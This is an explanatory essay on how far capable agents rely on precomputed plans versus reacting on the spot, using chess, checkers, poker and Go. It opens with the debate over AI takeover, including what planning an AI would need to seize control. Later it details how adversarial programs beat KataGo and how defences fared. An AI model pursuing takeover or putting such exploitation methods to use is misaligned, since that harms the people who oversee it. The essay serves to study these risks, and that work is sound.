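# Precomputed plans and adaptive reaction: how much planning a capable agent needs

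## What separates a precomputed plan from adaptive reaction?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a chess program, a delivery robot, a company, or a person driving a car. An agent can decide in advance what it will do or choose each step as the situation unfolds, and nearly every capable agent does some of both. How much each contributes has long been a practical question for people who build game programs and robots. It has also become part of an argument about AI takeover, where one or more AI systems gain control over humanity that humans cannot reverse.

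Some participants in that argument want an account of how AI would cause a catastrophe before they accept the danger. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, says his team tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They could not rule out engineered pathogens or very potent greenhouse gases, though both looked immensely hard to carry out. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, take catastrophic risk seriously but complain that AI safety researchers don't specify how an AI with the wrong objectives would cause large-scale damage.

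Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, respond in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* that nobody weaker than the chess program Stockfish can predict its moves, but anybody can predict that it will win. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group long associated with both men, took a milder position in an older appeal, *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*. It wrote that one can reason a good deal about takeover without a picture of how it happens, but that a list of routes would help people prepare.

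These writers are partly addressing different questions. Vermeer, like Dubber and Lazar, wants a human analyst to be able to describe a route. Others place the requirement on the AI itself. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists much better long-term autonomous planning among the abilities AI still lacks for such a catastrophe. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith counts an AI as trying to take over only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead to takeover. He concedes in a note that some takeover scenarios begin with an AI that merely wants a little more freedom or a few more resources. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares, cites as evidence against them that users rarely, if ever, catch an AI plotting to kill everyone.

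The Stockfish comparison is a fairly good argument against the demand on analysts. It is much less useful for determining what the AI would need, because Stockfish examines an enormous number of possible continuations before each move. Whether that counts as having a plan depends on how "plan" is defined.

### The terms, on a drive across a city

Suppose a driver wants to get from a house in the north of a city to a railway station in the south. The driver can cross the river between them by a bridge, a tunnel or a distant ring road. Roads close with little notice.

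A state is one way the world could be at a given moment. Here it includes the car's position and which roads are open. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Agent Design Space*, a section of their AI textbook, also count the agent's beliefs as part of the state. Beliefs matter on this drive because the driver may think the bridge is open when it has been shut for an hour. An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as turning left or stopping. A goal is a condition the agent wants to be true, either at the end (the car is at the station) or throughout (the tank is never empty).

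A fixed plan is a sequence of actions that the agent chooses beforehand and carries out whatever happens on the way. A driver might write down "second left, straight on, over the bridge, right at the church" and follow it. This takes little effort and works if the roads are open, but if the bridge is shut, the directions no longer get the driver there. Chess players have the same problem when they memorise moves that an engine has recommended. The German grandmaster Jan Gustafsson warns in TechSpot's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules* that such a player looks strong for as long as the opponent follows the prepared line, and may then lose without understanding why.

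A contingent plan has an action ready for each event that the agent foresees. For example, a driver might plan to take the tunnel if the bridge is closed, and the ring road if the tunnel is closed too. The plan is still made in advance, so it can fail when something happens that the driver didn't foresee. If a water main bursts on the approach to the tunnel while the tunnel itself is open, the driver may have no instruction to follow.

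A policy closes that gap by giving an action for every state. It is a function π from the set of states S to the set of actions A, where π(s) is the action the agent takes in state s. A table listing every state and its action quickly becomes too large to be practical. If thirty roads may each be open or closed, there are 2 to the power of 30 combinations, or 1,073,741,824, and the driver would need a separate entry for each combination at each junction. Poole and Mackworth use the same number to explain why designers prefer to describe a state by its features. A trained neural network can then compute the action from features such as the direction of the station and the closures nearby, without a table.

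Often the agent cannot see the whole state. The driver does not know whether the tunnel is open but did hear a traffic bulletin ten minutes ago. A good rule must then use past events as well as what is visible now. Barak and Edelman's account of machine learning in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* defines a strategy in this way, as a rule that picks an action based on the history of all earlier actions.

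Look-ahead search means examining possible future moves, and any replies to them, before choosing an action. At a junction with three exits, the driver might imagine taking each one, then each exit at the next junction, and so on. Looking five junctions ahead gives 3⁵, or 243, routes to consider, looking ten ahead gives 59,049, and looking twenty ahead gives about 3.5 billion. In a game, the opponent's possible replies add more branches. Barak and Edelman give the example of a queen sacrifice in chess that has no short justification. The sacrifice is correct because every possible reply has an answer, and every reply to that answer has one too, so the only full explanation is a gigantic tree of moves.

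A satellite navigation system replans. It works out a whole route, and when a road turns out to be closed, it works out a new one from the car's current position. Between closures, the driver carries out an ordinary plan.

Adaptive reaction means choosing the next action from the present situation, without committing to a sequence chosen earlier. The amount of thought behind each choice can vary. A driver who knows only that the station is to the south could take whichever open road points closest to south at every junction, though this crude rule may lead to a dead end. An agent that searches twenty moves ahead, then starts a new search on its next turn, is also reacting adaptively.

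### When the agent computes, and how far ahead it looks

When an agent thinks and how far ahead it looks are separate properties, though in everyday speech "planning" suggests thought that is early and far-sighted, and "reacting" suggests thought that is late and short-sighted. In *Planning with Certainty*, Poole and Mackworth describe planning as being about how an agent achieves its goals, and add that for all but the simplest goals the agent must reason about its future. That description doesn't specify when the reasoning happens, so an agent could do it a year ahead or in the second before it moves.

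*Agent Design Space* divides the question into two dimensions, the planning horizon, which is how far ahead the agent looks when it decides, and when the agent computes. A greedy agent looks one step ahead. Other agents look a fixed number of steps ahead, or as many as they need to reach a goal, such as a location they are travelling to. Some must plan to continue indefinitely, like the part of a legged robot that keeps it upright. On the second dimension, offline reasoning happens before the agent has to act, and online reasoning happens between observing the world and acting on it. For games, online reasoning is more conveniently called play-time computation.

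Putting the two together gives four combinations, all of them common.

| | Short way ahead | Long way ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Computing beforehand | Trained reflex: a driver brakes as soon as the car in front does | Endgame table: a chess program looks up its move in a stored solution that runs to the end of the game |
| Computing while acting | Short-range replanning: a driver finds a way round one closed street | Deep search during play: a chess engine examines long lines of moves and replies before it moves |

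The endgame table is the hardest case to describe in everyday language. It covers chess positions with only a few pieces left. Programmers build it backwards from the checkmates, first finding the positions one move away and continuing until every position in the set has a known result. During the game, the program does almost no computing because it only looks up the current position, yet its move takes account of everything up to a checkmate that may be dozens of moves away.

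Deep search works in the opposite way, and it can stop before it reaches the fact that decides the game. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a position in which Stockfish recommended a line that kept an advantage in pieces but led only to a draw. The engine's evaluation changed after it went through the moves one by one.

What counts as "a long way" also depends on the task. Barak and Edelman class winning a game of chess as a short-term goal, along with designing a bridge, because they reserve "long-term" for strategies that take years and involve large numbers of people, such as running a country. On that scale, both right-hand cells of the table are short-term. A program's ability to look forty moves ahead in chess is therefore, by itself, weak evidence about whether it can plan over a decade.

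One agent can occupy several cells at once. The driver has a plan for the day and a route for this trip, and brakes without thinking. Similarly, Poole and Mackworth's delivery robot may compute its schedule before the day begins, but it cannot plan for the particular people it will meet in the corridors, so it must either prepare for every eventuality or reason on the spot when one arises.

Reasoning on the spot delays action, and delay can make even a better answer less valuable. Poole and Mackworth illustrate this with an algorithm that always has an answer ready and improves it over time, while a penalty for delay grows steadily. In their example, the agent does best to think for about 2.5 units of time and then act. After 4.3 units, the improved answer is worth less than the first guess would have been at the start. A driver who sits at a green light comparing the bridge with the tunnel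 has thought for too long. The agent usually does not know the best time to stop thinking, and working that out takes time too.

### Why a reactive agent may be well prepared

Someone who has driven a taxi in the same city for twenty years turns into the right side street without visible deliberation. The decision takes almost no time because the driver has already done the work over those years. The same is true of a trained policy. During training, a procedure adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the network produces good actions more often. Afterwards, it produces an action from the current situation with a small and roughly constant amount of computation. Its parameters hold the results of training, though not as a stored route that anyone could print out.

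The amount of preparation can be very large. When GPT-3 was a leading language model, Barak and Edelman estimated that a worker reads or hears about 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) a year and that future AIs would train on about a trillion. At that rate, a worker would need half a million years on the job to take in as many tokens. Their essay says five million years, apparently because of a division error.

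Preparation of this kind can also be far-sighted. Barak and Edelman's main example is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by reinforcement learning, in which the learner tries actions and receives a reward for good results. Because the reward came from winning the game, training could favour a move that lost a queen but led to a win much later. So a policy may choose moves for their distant results without doing any look-ahead search while it acts. Its place in the table depends on how distant the results rewarded in training were.

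Barak and Edelman also describe a difficulty with training for distant results. Suppose the learner gets its only reward after H steps and each step has a probability p of ruining the attempt. The share of attempts that earn any reward is then (1 − p)^H. With p at 5%, about 60% of attempts survive ten steps and only about 0.6% survive a hundred, which leaves the learner very little to learn from. Chess softens the problem because the legal moves are few and a program can go back to an earlier position and try something else, whereas a driver who has missed the train cannot return to the last junction and take the tunnel.

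Preparation stored in parameters can also go out of date. If the city makes a street one-way, the taxi driver's habit is wrong until experience corrects it. A network whose parameters no longer change will repeat the error unless it can observe and use the new sign. The agent is as reactive as before, but it lacks the right preparation for the changed street.

### Elo ratings

An Elo rating measures playing strength from a player's results, regardless of how the player chooses its moves, so it can be used to compare a program that searches with one that does not. If one player is rated d points above another, its expected score per game (counting 1 for a win and one half for a draw) is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 0.76, and a lead of 400 points gives about 0.91.

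titotal's *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* puts a chess master's rating at about 2200, that of the world's top player, Magnus Carlsen, at 2853, and that of the engine Stockfish 14 at an estimated 3549. The Elo formula would give Carlsen an expected score of just under 0.02 per game against Stockfish, equivalent to roughly one draw and 27 losses in 28 games, though titotal cautions that such estimates are crude when the rating gap is very large.

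## When does a strategy worked out in advance win?

An Elo rating such as Stockfish's summarises a program's results against the opponents it has met. Researchers have solved a few games, which means they have produced a strategy for each that has a proven result against every possible opponent.

Victor Allis described three levels of solving a game in 1994. At the lowest, people know who wins with perfect play but not how. For example, the first player can win Hex on large boards, but nobody knows the winning strategy. A weak solution includes a strategy that gets the best achievable result from the starting position. A strong solution does the same for every legal position, including those that only bad play would reach.

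### Checkers

Checkers on an 8×8 board has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. In 2007, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues announced a weak solution in *Checkers Is Solved*, showing that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They had started in 1989, and at the peak of the work in 1992 they used more than 200 processors at once.

One program worked backwards from the end of the game, listing every position with one piece on the board, then every position with two, and so on up to ten. A capture always leads to a position with fewer pieces, whose result the program has already worked out. This produced a database of 39 trillion positions, each labelled as a win, a loss or a draw. Other programs searched forwards from the opening until their lines of play reached the database. This took fairly few moves, because players must capture whenever they can, so the board empties quickly.

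The forward search covered only about 10¹⁴ positions, or one for every five million in the game. It could skip the rest because a strategy needs only one good move at each of its own turns, though it must answer every move the opponent might make. If each player always has eight legal moves, there are 8¹⁰ possible sequences of ten moves, counting both sides, or a little over a billion. If a program has to consider only one move per turn for one of the players, 8⁵ sequences remain, or 32,768.

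The finished checkers program can't lose, whichever colour it plays. No human has met that standard. Even Marion Tinsley, whom Schaeffer and colleagues consider the greatest checkers player who ever lived, lost three games between 1950 and 1991. But the researchers needed to prove only that the program gets at least a draw, so if the opponent blunders, the proof may not contain the winning reply.

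Even this strategy, the best-known example of complete preparation, is not entirely stored and relies on some computation during play. The researchers kept about ten million positions from the forward search, because saving every line as far as the database would have taken many tens of terabytes. When a game goes beyond those positions, the program searches for roughly two minutes to connect it to the database.

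### Poker

Hidden cards make preparation harder. Heads-up limit hold'em is a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes and a cap on the number of raises. It has 3.16 × 10¹⁷ possible states, fewer than checkers, but a player can't tell many of them apart because they differ only in the opponent's cards. That leaves 3.19 × 10¹⁴ distinct decision points. A strategy must give a probability for every action at each one, because a player who always bets with strong cards and never with weak ones reveals their hand's strength.

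Bowling, Burch and colleagues computed a poker strategy in advance in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017), an extended version of a 2015 paper, and called the program Cepheus. They were looking for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better on average by switching.

Their method is a form of self-play. At each decision point, the program keeps a running total of regret for every action, meaning how much more it would have won by taking that action all along. It picks actions in proportion to their positive regret. If calling has a regret of 30, raising 10 and folding −50, the program calls three times in four, raises once in four and never folds. The researchers' improved version, CFR+, resets negative totals to zero, so the program can fold again as soon as folding would have helped. In the older version, the total for folding would first have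 to rise from −50 to above zero.

The computation took 1,579 passes through the whole game, 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores, and 10.9 terabytes of disk. An opponent who knew the full strategy and played the best counter to it would gain 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the unit of stakes) per game, so the strategy isn't an exact equilibrium.

To show how little that is, the researchers imagined someone playing that perfect counter for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the lifetime average is uncertain by 1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000, or roughly 1 thousandth of a big blind, at the confidence level they chose. A smaller edge could be mistaken for luck, so they call the game "essentially weakly solved". The guarantee holds on average, since anyone can still lose a particular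 hand.

Bowling and colleagues also tested Cepheus against the University of Alberta's earlier poker programs, and I think the results matter more for this topic than the solution itself. Hyperborean, the university's 2009 program, lost only 18.9 thousandths of a big blind per game to Cepheus. The best possible counter to Hyperborean would have won 440.8, more than twenty times as much. Ordinary matches hardly revealed this weakness. Cepheus didn't exploit it because an equilibrium strategy is designed to protect its user against every opponent, not to target the faults of one.

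### Chess

Chess has been solved only for positions with few pieces left. In 2012, researchers at Moscow State University completed endgame tables for positions with up to seven pieces, counting the two kings. The tables give the result and the number of moves to checkmate for each of more than 400 trillion positions. Some of the wins take more than 500 moves, far more than any player could work out at the board. The tables are a strong solution of this part of the game, except that they leave out castling and ignore the rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

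A full chess set has 32 pieces. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that chess has between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions, roughly the square of the number for checkers. Even at the lower estimate, the seven-piece tables cover about one chess position in 10²⁵. The checkers team stored 154 positions in each byte. At that rate, a table for all of chess would take more than 10³⁷ bytes.

Faster computers only modestly increase how much of a game can be worked out in advance. The checkers database for eight pieces took seven years to build, from 1989 to 1996, and in 2001 the team could do the same work in a month, more than eighty times faster. In chess, adding one piece multiplies the number of positions by roughly a hundred, so a similar speed-up wouldn't quite be enough for eight-piece tables. No-limit poker, where players choose the size of their bets, is also far too large to work out completely in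 advance, and the best programs combine a prepared strategy with search.

### The dispute over universal plans

Roboticists faced a version of this problem in the 1980s. A robot that follows a fixed plan is stuck when somebody moves the object it was about to pick up. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (1987), Marcel Schoppers proposed a program that would work backwards from the goal and produce a reaction for every situation the robot could be in, including those caused by somebody interfering. He called this set of reactions a universal plan, which is a policy in the terms used here.

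Matthew Ginsberg objected in *Universal Planning* (1989) that such plans grow exponentially. As with the driver's road closures, n on-off sensors give 2ⁿ situations. Schoppers didn't intend to store a literal table, but Ginsberg argued that almost all of these plans have no short description. Even if the robot has only two actions, there are 2 to the power of 2ⁿ ways to assign an action to every situation, far more than there are short descriptions. One task he thought no compact universal plan could handle was stacking lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake".

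David Chapman replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989) with a program, Blockhead, that stacked the blocks. He accepted the counting but denied that it applied to useful plans. Almost all possible plans are random lists of actions, but useful ones have structure. For example, the rule "find the block with the next letter, clear whatever is on top of it, and put it on the stack" doesn't get longer when more blocks are on the table.

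The penguin in the title refers to Pengi, a program by Chapman and Philip Agre, described in *Pengi* (1987). It played an arcade game called Pengo, in which a penguin moves through a maze of ice blocks, chased by bees, and can kick the blocks at them. Pengi made no plans and kept no map of the maze. It represented things by their relation to what it was doing, such as "the bee that is chasing me", and a fixed network of simple rules turned those descriptions into the next move, so one rule about the chasing bee covered every bee in every part of the maze. Pengi wasn't as good as a practised human player, but it could line up a block behind a bee and kick it without planning the sequence beforehand.

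Chapman has the stronger argument about size, since a good policy for an enormous game can evidently be compact. Go, a board game in which players surround territory with black and white stones, has around 10¹⁷² possible positions. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, has a trained network that picks a move in any of them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that this network, without any search, plays about as well as one of the top hundred players in Europe.

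A compact policy may still be wrong in some situations. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) tested the full program, with search, on Go endgame puzzles for which a solver had computed perfect play. KataGo succeeded in 90.8% of its matches against the solver. A table built backwards from the end of the game would have scored 100%. Ginsberg's problem therefore partly remains, in the form of errors in situations the designers may not know about.

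### Preparing only the opening

Most human preparation is partial. Chess grandmasters study openings with engines before a game, memorise long lines of moves and replies, and hope to reach a position they understand better than their opponent does. Jan Gustafsson has warned about players who are lost when the memorised line ends, and his warning applies to all preparation of this kind.

Some organisers try to remove the advantage of preparing openings. In tournament checkers, they draw the first three moves at random, because players find the standard start boring. Chess960, which Bobby Fischer introduced in 1996, shuffles the back row of pieces before each game, keeping the bishops on opposite colours and the king between the rooks. This gives 960 starting positions, too many for a human to prepare in depth.

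Chess960 shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, so if elite players owed their rank mainly to opening study, their rankings should change considerably in that game. The best-known results conflict. In the final of the first official world championship in 2019, Wesley So beat Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion in ordinary chess, by 13.5 to 2.5. But Carlsen won all nine of his games at a large open Chess960 tournament in Germany in 2025. A single match and a single tournament are weak evidence. A proper measure would compare the same players' ratings over many games in both forms of chess. I suspect preparation decides a fair number of individual games between near-equals but has much less effect on which players reach that level.

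A Go match in July 2026 illustrates what opening preparation can do. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, a head start worth about 18 points. He had studied the program for months, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

On its second move of the first game, KataGo placed a stone further from Shin's corner than human players usually do. Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, reports Shin's view that the move may have lost KataGo about a point. But it also made his last month of preparation useless, and he lost the game. An opponent can often leave a prepared line by accepting a slightly worse position, which is worthwhile if the rest of the game is difficult enough.

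The second game went the other way. The players followed a known corner sequence for more than 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* says KataGo began the sequence. IBTimes Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* says Shin steered the game into it and chose a more complex variation than he needed to. Either way, Shin played his part without error and kept most of his head start, with less of the board left for KataGo to complicate. He still had to win a fight in the center that he hadn't prepared for, and he won the game by 4.5 points.

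Shin also won the third game, by 11.5 points. The Korea Times reports that he wasn't confident he could beat KataGo consistently even with the 18-point handicap. Three games can't separate the effect of his study from luck or the handicap, but they suggest that partial preparation helps most when it leaves fewer unfamiliar positions to deal with afterwards.

### Preparing for one opponent

Shin needed a head start. A much weaker player can beat KataGo without one, provided that somebody has prepared specifically for KataGo.

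Wang and colleagues trained a second program, called an adversary, on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could feed any position into KataGo's network and get the output, but it had no access to the network's parameters. While searching, it used that output to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, and as it learned to win, it moved on to stronger versions and then to versions with more search.

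The first adversary exploited the rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game with the adversary ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing prematurely, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Repeating the training against the patched program produced a much more serious attack. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary places a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo misses many chances to save its stones, and the adversary captures the whole ring at once. This cyclic attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against an unpatched KataGo with enough search to play far better than any human.

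Human amateurs easily beat the adversary, which is a poor Go player even though it beats an excellent one. The three form a cycle, so neither Elo ratings nor any other ranking from weakest to strongest can describe them.

The attack is a general strategy that a person can learn, not a memorised sequence of moves. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the paper's authors, studied the adversary's games and then used the strategy without computer help. He won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. A professional with that advantage would beat practically anyone. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, a different Go program, while the adversary, without retraining, won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero. The comparison is informal, but a person who understands the weakness seems able to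 adapt the strategy to an unfamiliar opponent better than the program that discovered it.

### Why search did not save KataGo

KataGo often failed to detect until too late that it was about to lose a large group, even though it examines possible continuations before each move. Its search relies on its network to propose moves to examine and to estimate who is winning in the positions it reaches. In these games, the estimate was badly wrong. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the figure often collapsed only one move before the capture. A search that keeps reaching positions rated as winning is unlikely to explore much of the line in which the ring is captured.

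More search helped KataGo somewhat, but it still lost most of its games against the cyclic attack. Go researchers measure search in visits, each of which is one pass through the tree of possible moves. The attack won 97.3% of games when KataGo made 4,096 visits per move, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million, although Wang and colleagues played only 50 games at each of the two higher settings. Ten million visits is more than 2,000 times as much search as 4,096, and takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

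The adversary used only 600 search visits per move, and giving it more didn't improve its results. Its advantage came from what it had learned about KataGo before the game.

Researchers are less sure why the network misjudges these positions. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Beyond the board* guessed that the newer attacks put the collapse too many moves ahead for the network to detect. KataGo's developer, David Wu, suspected the network's convolutional design, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might fail to follow a group all the way around a large ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested Wu's idea by training a Go program built on a vision transformer, which relates distant parts of the board directly. It also lost to the cyclic attack. They now suspect self-play training, because a program that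 practises only against itself may seldom meet an opponent that builds these rings, and so have little chance to learn how to judge them.

### The defences so far

Wu began adding cyclic positions to KataGo's training in December 2022. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network using only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, for about half as long as its original training. Its win rate rose back to 47% at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the same attack.

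Tseng and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was Wu's, which by then had over twice as much of this training. For the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The third was the vision transformer. They then trained new attackers against each finished program. The table gives their main results and one figure (27%) from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI.

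| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | The same cyclic attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
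| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, by an attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | The same separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack exploits a new kind of mistake. KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, playing as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. The network makes this mistake even though its input shows which moves the rule forbids.

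The defences helped to some extent. The nine-round version of KataGo usually beat every attacker it had trained against, and the separately trained attacker was nearly useless once KataGo searched more deeply. Finding new attacks also took more computation than finding the first ones, but still much less than training the defended programs, at around 5% as much in one case and 26% in another. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, and Tseng and colleagues say that people find the variations about equally easy to defend against. KataGo apparently learned to handle the rings it had seen without learning how to handle rings in general.

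These results suggest that a defender can block any particular attack with little computation, but an attacker who is free to prepare again will find another. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defence. Tseng and colleagues think a much larger collection of attacks might eventually cover the gaps in the defence, if researchers can generate attacks with less computation. They also suggest updating the defended program while attackers are still learning to beat it. All of the attacks above relied on a frozen copy of KataGo that the attacker could practise against without limit.

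## How far ahead do human experts look?

In the tests against the cyclic attack, KataGo made up to ten million passes through the tree of possible moves before playing a stone. According to *Intelligence and chess* (Gobet and Campitelli, 2002), a chess grandmaster rarely searches more than a hundred moves before choosing one. Psychologists have argued since the 1940s about how grandmasters play so well with so little search, and how much of their strength comes from what they learned before the game.

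### De Groot's chess players

The argument goes back to *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978), the English edition of a dissertation that Adriaan de Groot published in Dutch in 1946. De Groot, a psychology student and international chess player, ran his experiments between 1938 and 1943. He showed players an unfamiliar position from a real game and asked them to choose a move as if they were in a tournament, saying everything that came to mind. His subjects ranged from club players to six grandmasters, including the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe.

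The masters calculated no further ahead than weaker players, although De Groot had expected them to. The table compares five grandmasters with five "experts", a rank just below master, on a position where White could force a win. A half-move is one move by one player.

| Average per player | Grandmasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking time | 9.6 minutes | 12.8 minutes |
| Different first moves considered | 4.2 | 3.4 |
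| Moves mentioned, for either side | 35.0 | 30.8 |
| Longest line examined | 6.8 half-moves | 6.6 half-moves |

Alekhine's longest line was five half-moves, while one of the experts reached ten. Yet four of the five grandmasters would almost certainly have won from the position, and all five experts missed the winning move. It gave up a strong attacking bishop for a knight, and many of the weaker players never mentioned it. A few moves of calculation showed the grandmasters that White would stand better, so they didn't need to work out the whole win.

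De Groot concluded that the grandmasters' advantage lay in knowing almost at once where to search. His figures on depth are weaker evidence than they look, though, because they come from ten players and one position and include only moves the players said aloud. Alekhine gave little more than a summary of his thoughts, so he may have looked further than five half-moves. The position was also difficult mainly because the right first move looked unnatural, so players who thought of it had little reason to search deeply, and deep search could be useless to the rest.

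### What a master sees in five seconds

If masters know where to search, they should already differ from other players in the first few seconds. De Groot tested this in 1944 by showing four players fourteen positions, mostly for two to ten seconds each, and asking them to reproduce the board from memory. Euwe and de Groot himself, who was the master-level subject, each earned 93% of the available points. An expert earned 68% and a weaker club player 51%. The sample was tiny, with one player per rank, and de Groot had designed the scoring himself. But the two weaker players did much worse even though he gave them slightly longer to look.

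In one of these tests, de Groot remembered what the pieces could do better than where they stood. The experimenter had put a black pawn where a bishop belonged by mistake. While reconstructing the position, de Groot felt sure that Black must have a bishop somewhere, but he ruled out one square after another because he would have noticed a bishop there attacking a pawn or blocking the queen.

In 1973 the American psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon ran a version of the memory test in which they showed positions to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner for five seconds at a time. The master recalled far more pieces than the other two when the positions came from real games, but this advantage almost disappeared when the pieces stood on random squares. He did better on real positions because he recognised familiar groups of pieces and could remember each group as a single item,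 not simply because he had a better memory.

Chase and Simon estimated that a master knows 50,000 to 100,000 such patterns and needs about ten years of serious play to acquire them, as Kahneman and Klein report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Gobet and Campitelli put the number above 100,000. On this theory, a pattern brings plausible moves to mind, which is why a grandmaster can consider so few. In the terms used here, the patterns are a large part of a policy that the player can apply in seconds.

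However, good recall doesn't prove that experts use remembered patterns to choose their moves. Somebody who has spent ten years looking at chess positions would probably remember them well even if the memories contributed nothing to their play.

### Chess without time to think

Fast games offer a more direct test, because players keep their knowledge but lose most of their time to search. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) analysed tournaments of blitz chess, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game. Over forty moves, that is 7.5 seconds a move, less than 5% of the normal time. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' overall ratings. Blitz also tended to narrow the gaps between players, though less so among stronger ones. This suggests that search accounts for some of the difference in skill, but a smaller part of it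 near the top.

Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon made a similar argument in 1996, based on simultaneous exhibitions by Garry Kasparov, then world champion. Kasparov played around half a dozen strong opponents at once, dividing his thinking time among them, yet he performed only slightly below his tournament standard. Gobet and Simon concluded that recognition contributes much more to play at this level than look-ahead does.

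Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst disputed this in 2003. They used a chess program to find the blunders a group of grandmasters made in slow and rapid games. The same players made more and larger blunders when they had less time.

Both findings can be true because ratings measure players relative to one another. If haste makes everyone play worse, the order can stay the same while the quality of the moves, which Chabris and Hearst measured, falls. Players also still search to some extent in blitz. A player who calculates well in ten minutes probably also calculates well in seven seconds, so some of Burns's 81% may come from fast search rather than recognition. Burns calls search "undoubtedly important".

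### Does practice lengthen the search?

Later studies found larger differences in search between stronger and weaker chess players than de Groot had. In 1981 Neil Charness reported that average search depth rose by about 0.5 half-moves for every 200 Elo points, among players ranked no higher than expert. *The Cognitive Psychology of Chess* reports that Gobet tested 48 Swiss players and found that the stronger ones searched more deeply on average, though their longest lines were no longer than weaker players'. De Groot's table gives only the longest line, so it could have missed a difference in average depth.

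How far players search also depends on the position. Campitelli and Gobet (2004) gave players very complex positions and found that skill strongly affected how deeply, quickly and widely they searched. Some totals were ten times those in earlier studies, so the figure of a hundred moves probably describes ordinary positions better than difficult ones. However, Connors, Burns and Campitelli (2011), in *Expertise in complex decision making*, repeated de Groot's procedure with 22 players and two positions, and their results supported his overall conclusions. Grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the weaker players, and both groups searched much faster than players in the older studies.

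Think-aloud studies all depend on what players say. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) instead tried to infer players' search from their moves. Chess is too complicated for this method, and researchers have struggled to predict individual players' moves in it. The team therefore used a game in which two people take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins. It takes a minute to learn, but has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ positions in which the game is not yet over.

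The researchers wrote a program that chooses moves roughly as they thought a person would. It gives each position a quick score based on the patterns of pieces on the board, then looks ahead along whichever line seems best so far. In the paper's example, Black has two candidate moves with scores of 2.3 and 1.8. The program examines White's replies to the first move and finds one that lowers that move's score to 0.3, so the second move now looks better. The program also drops moves with poor scores without searching them further, and it randomly overlooks some patterns, as an inattentive player might.

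For each participant, the researchers adjusted the program's settings, such as how many positions it examines and how often it overlooks something, until its choices resembled that person's. The adjusted program then predicted 40.8% of the moves not used in the fitting. A random guess on an empty board would be right 2.8% of the time. The program's searches also correlated with how long people took over their moves (0.35) and, in a smaller experiment with ten players, with which squares they looked at (0.54). These correlations are moderate, but the researchers had not fitted the program to either kind of data.

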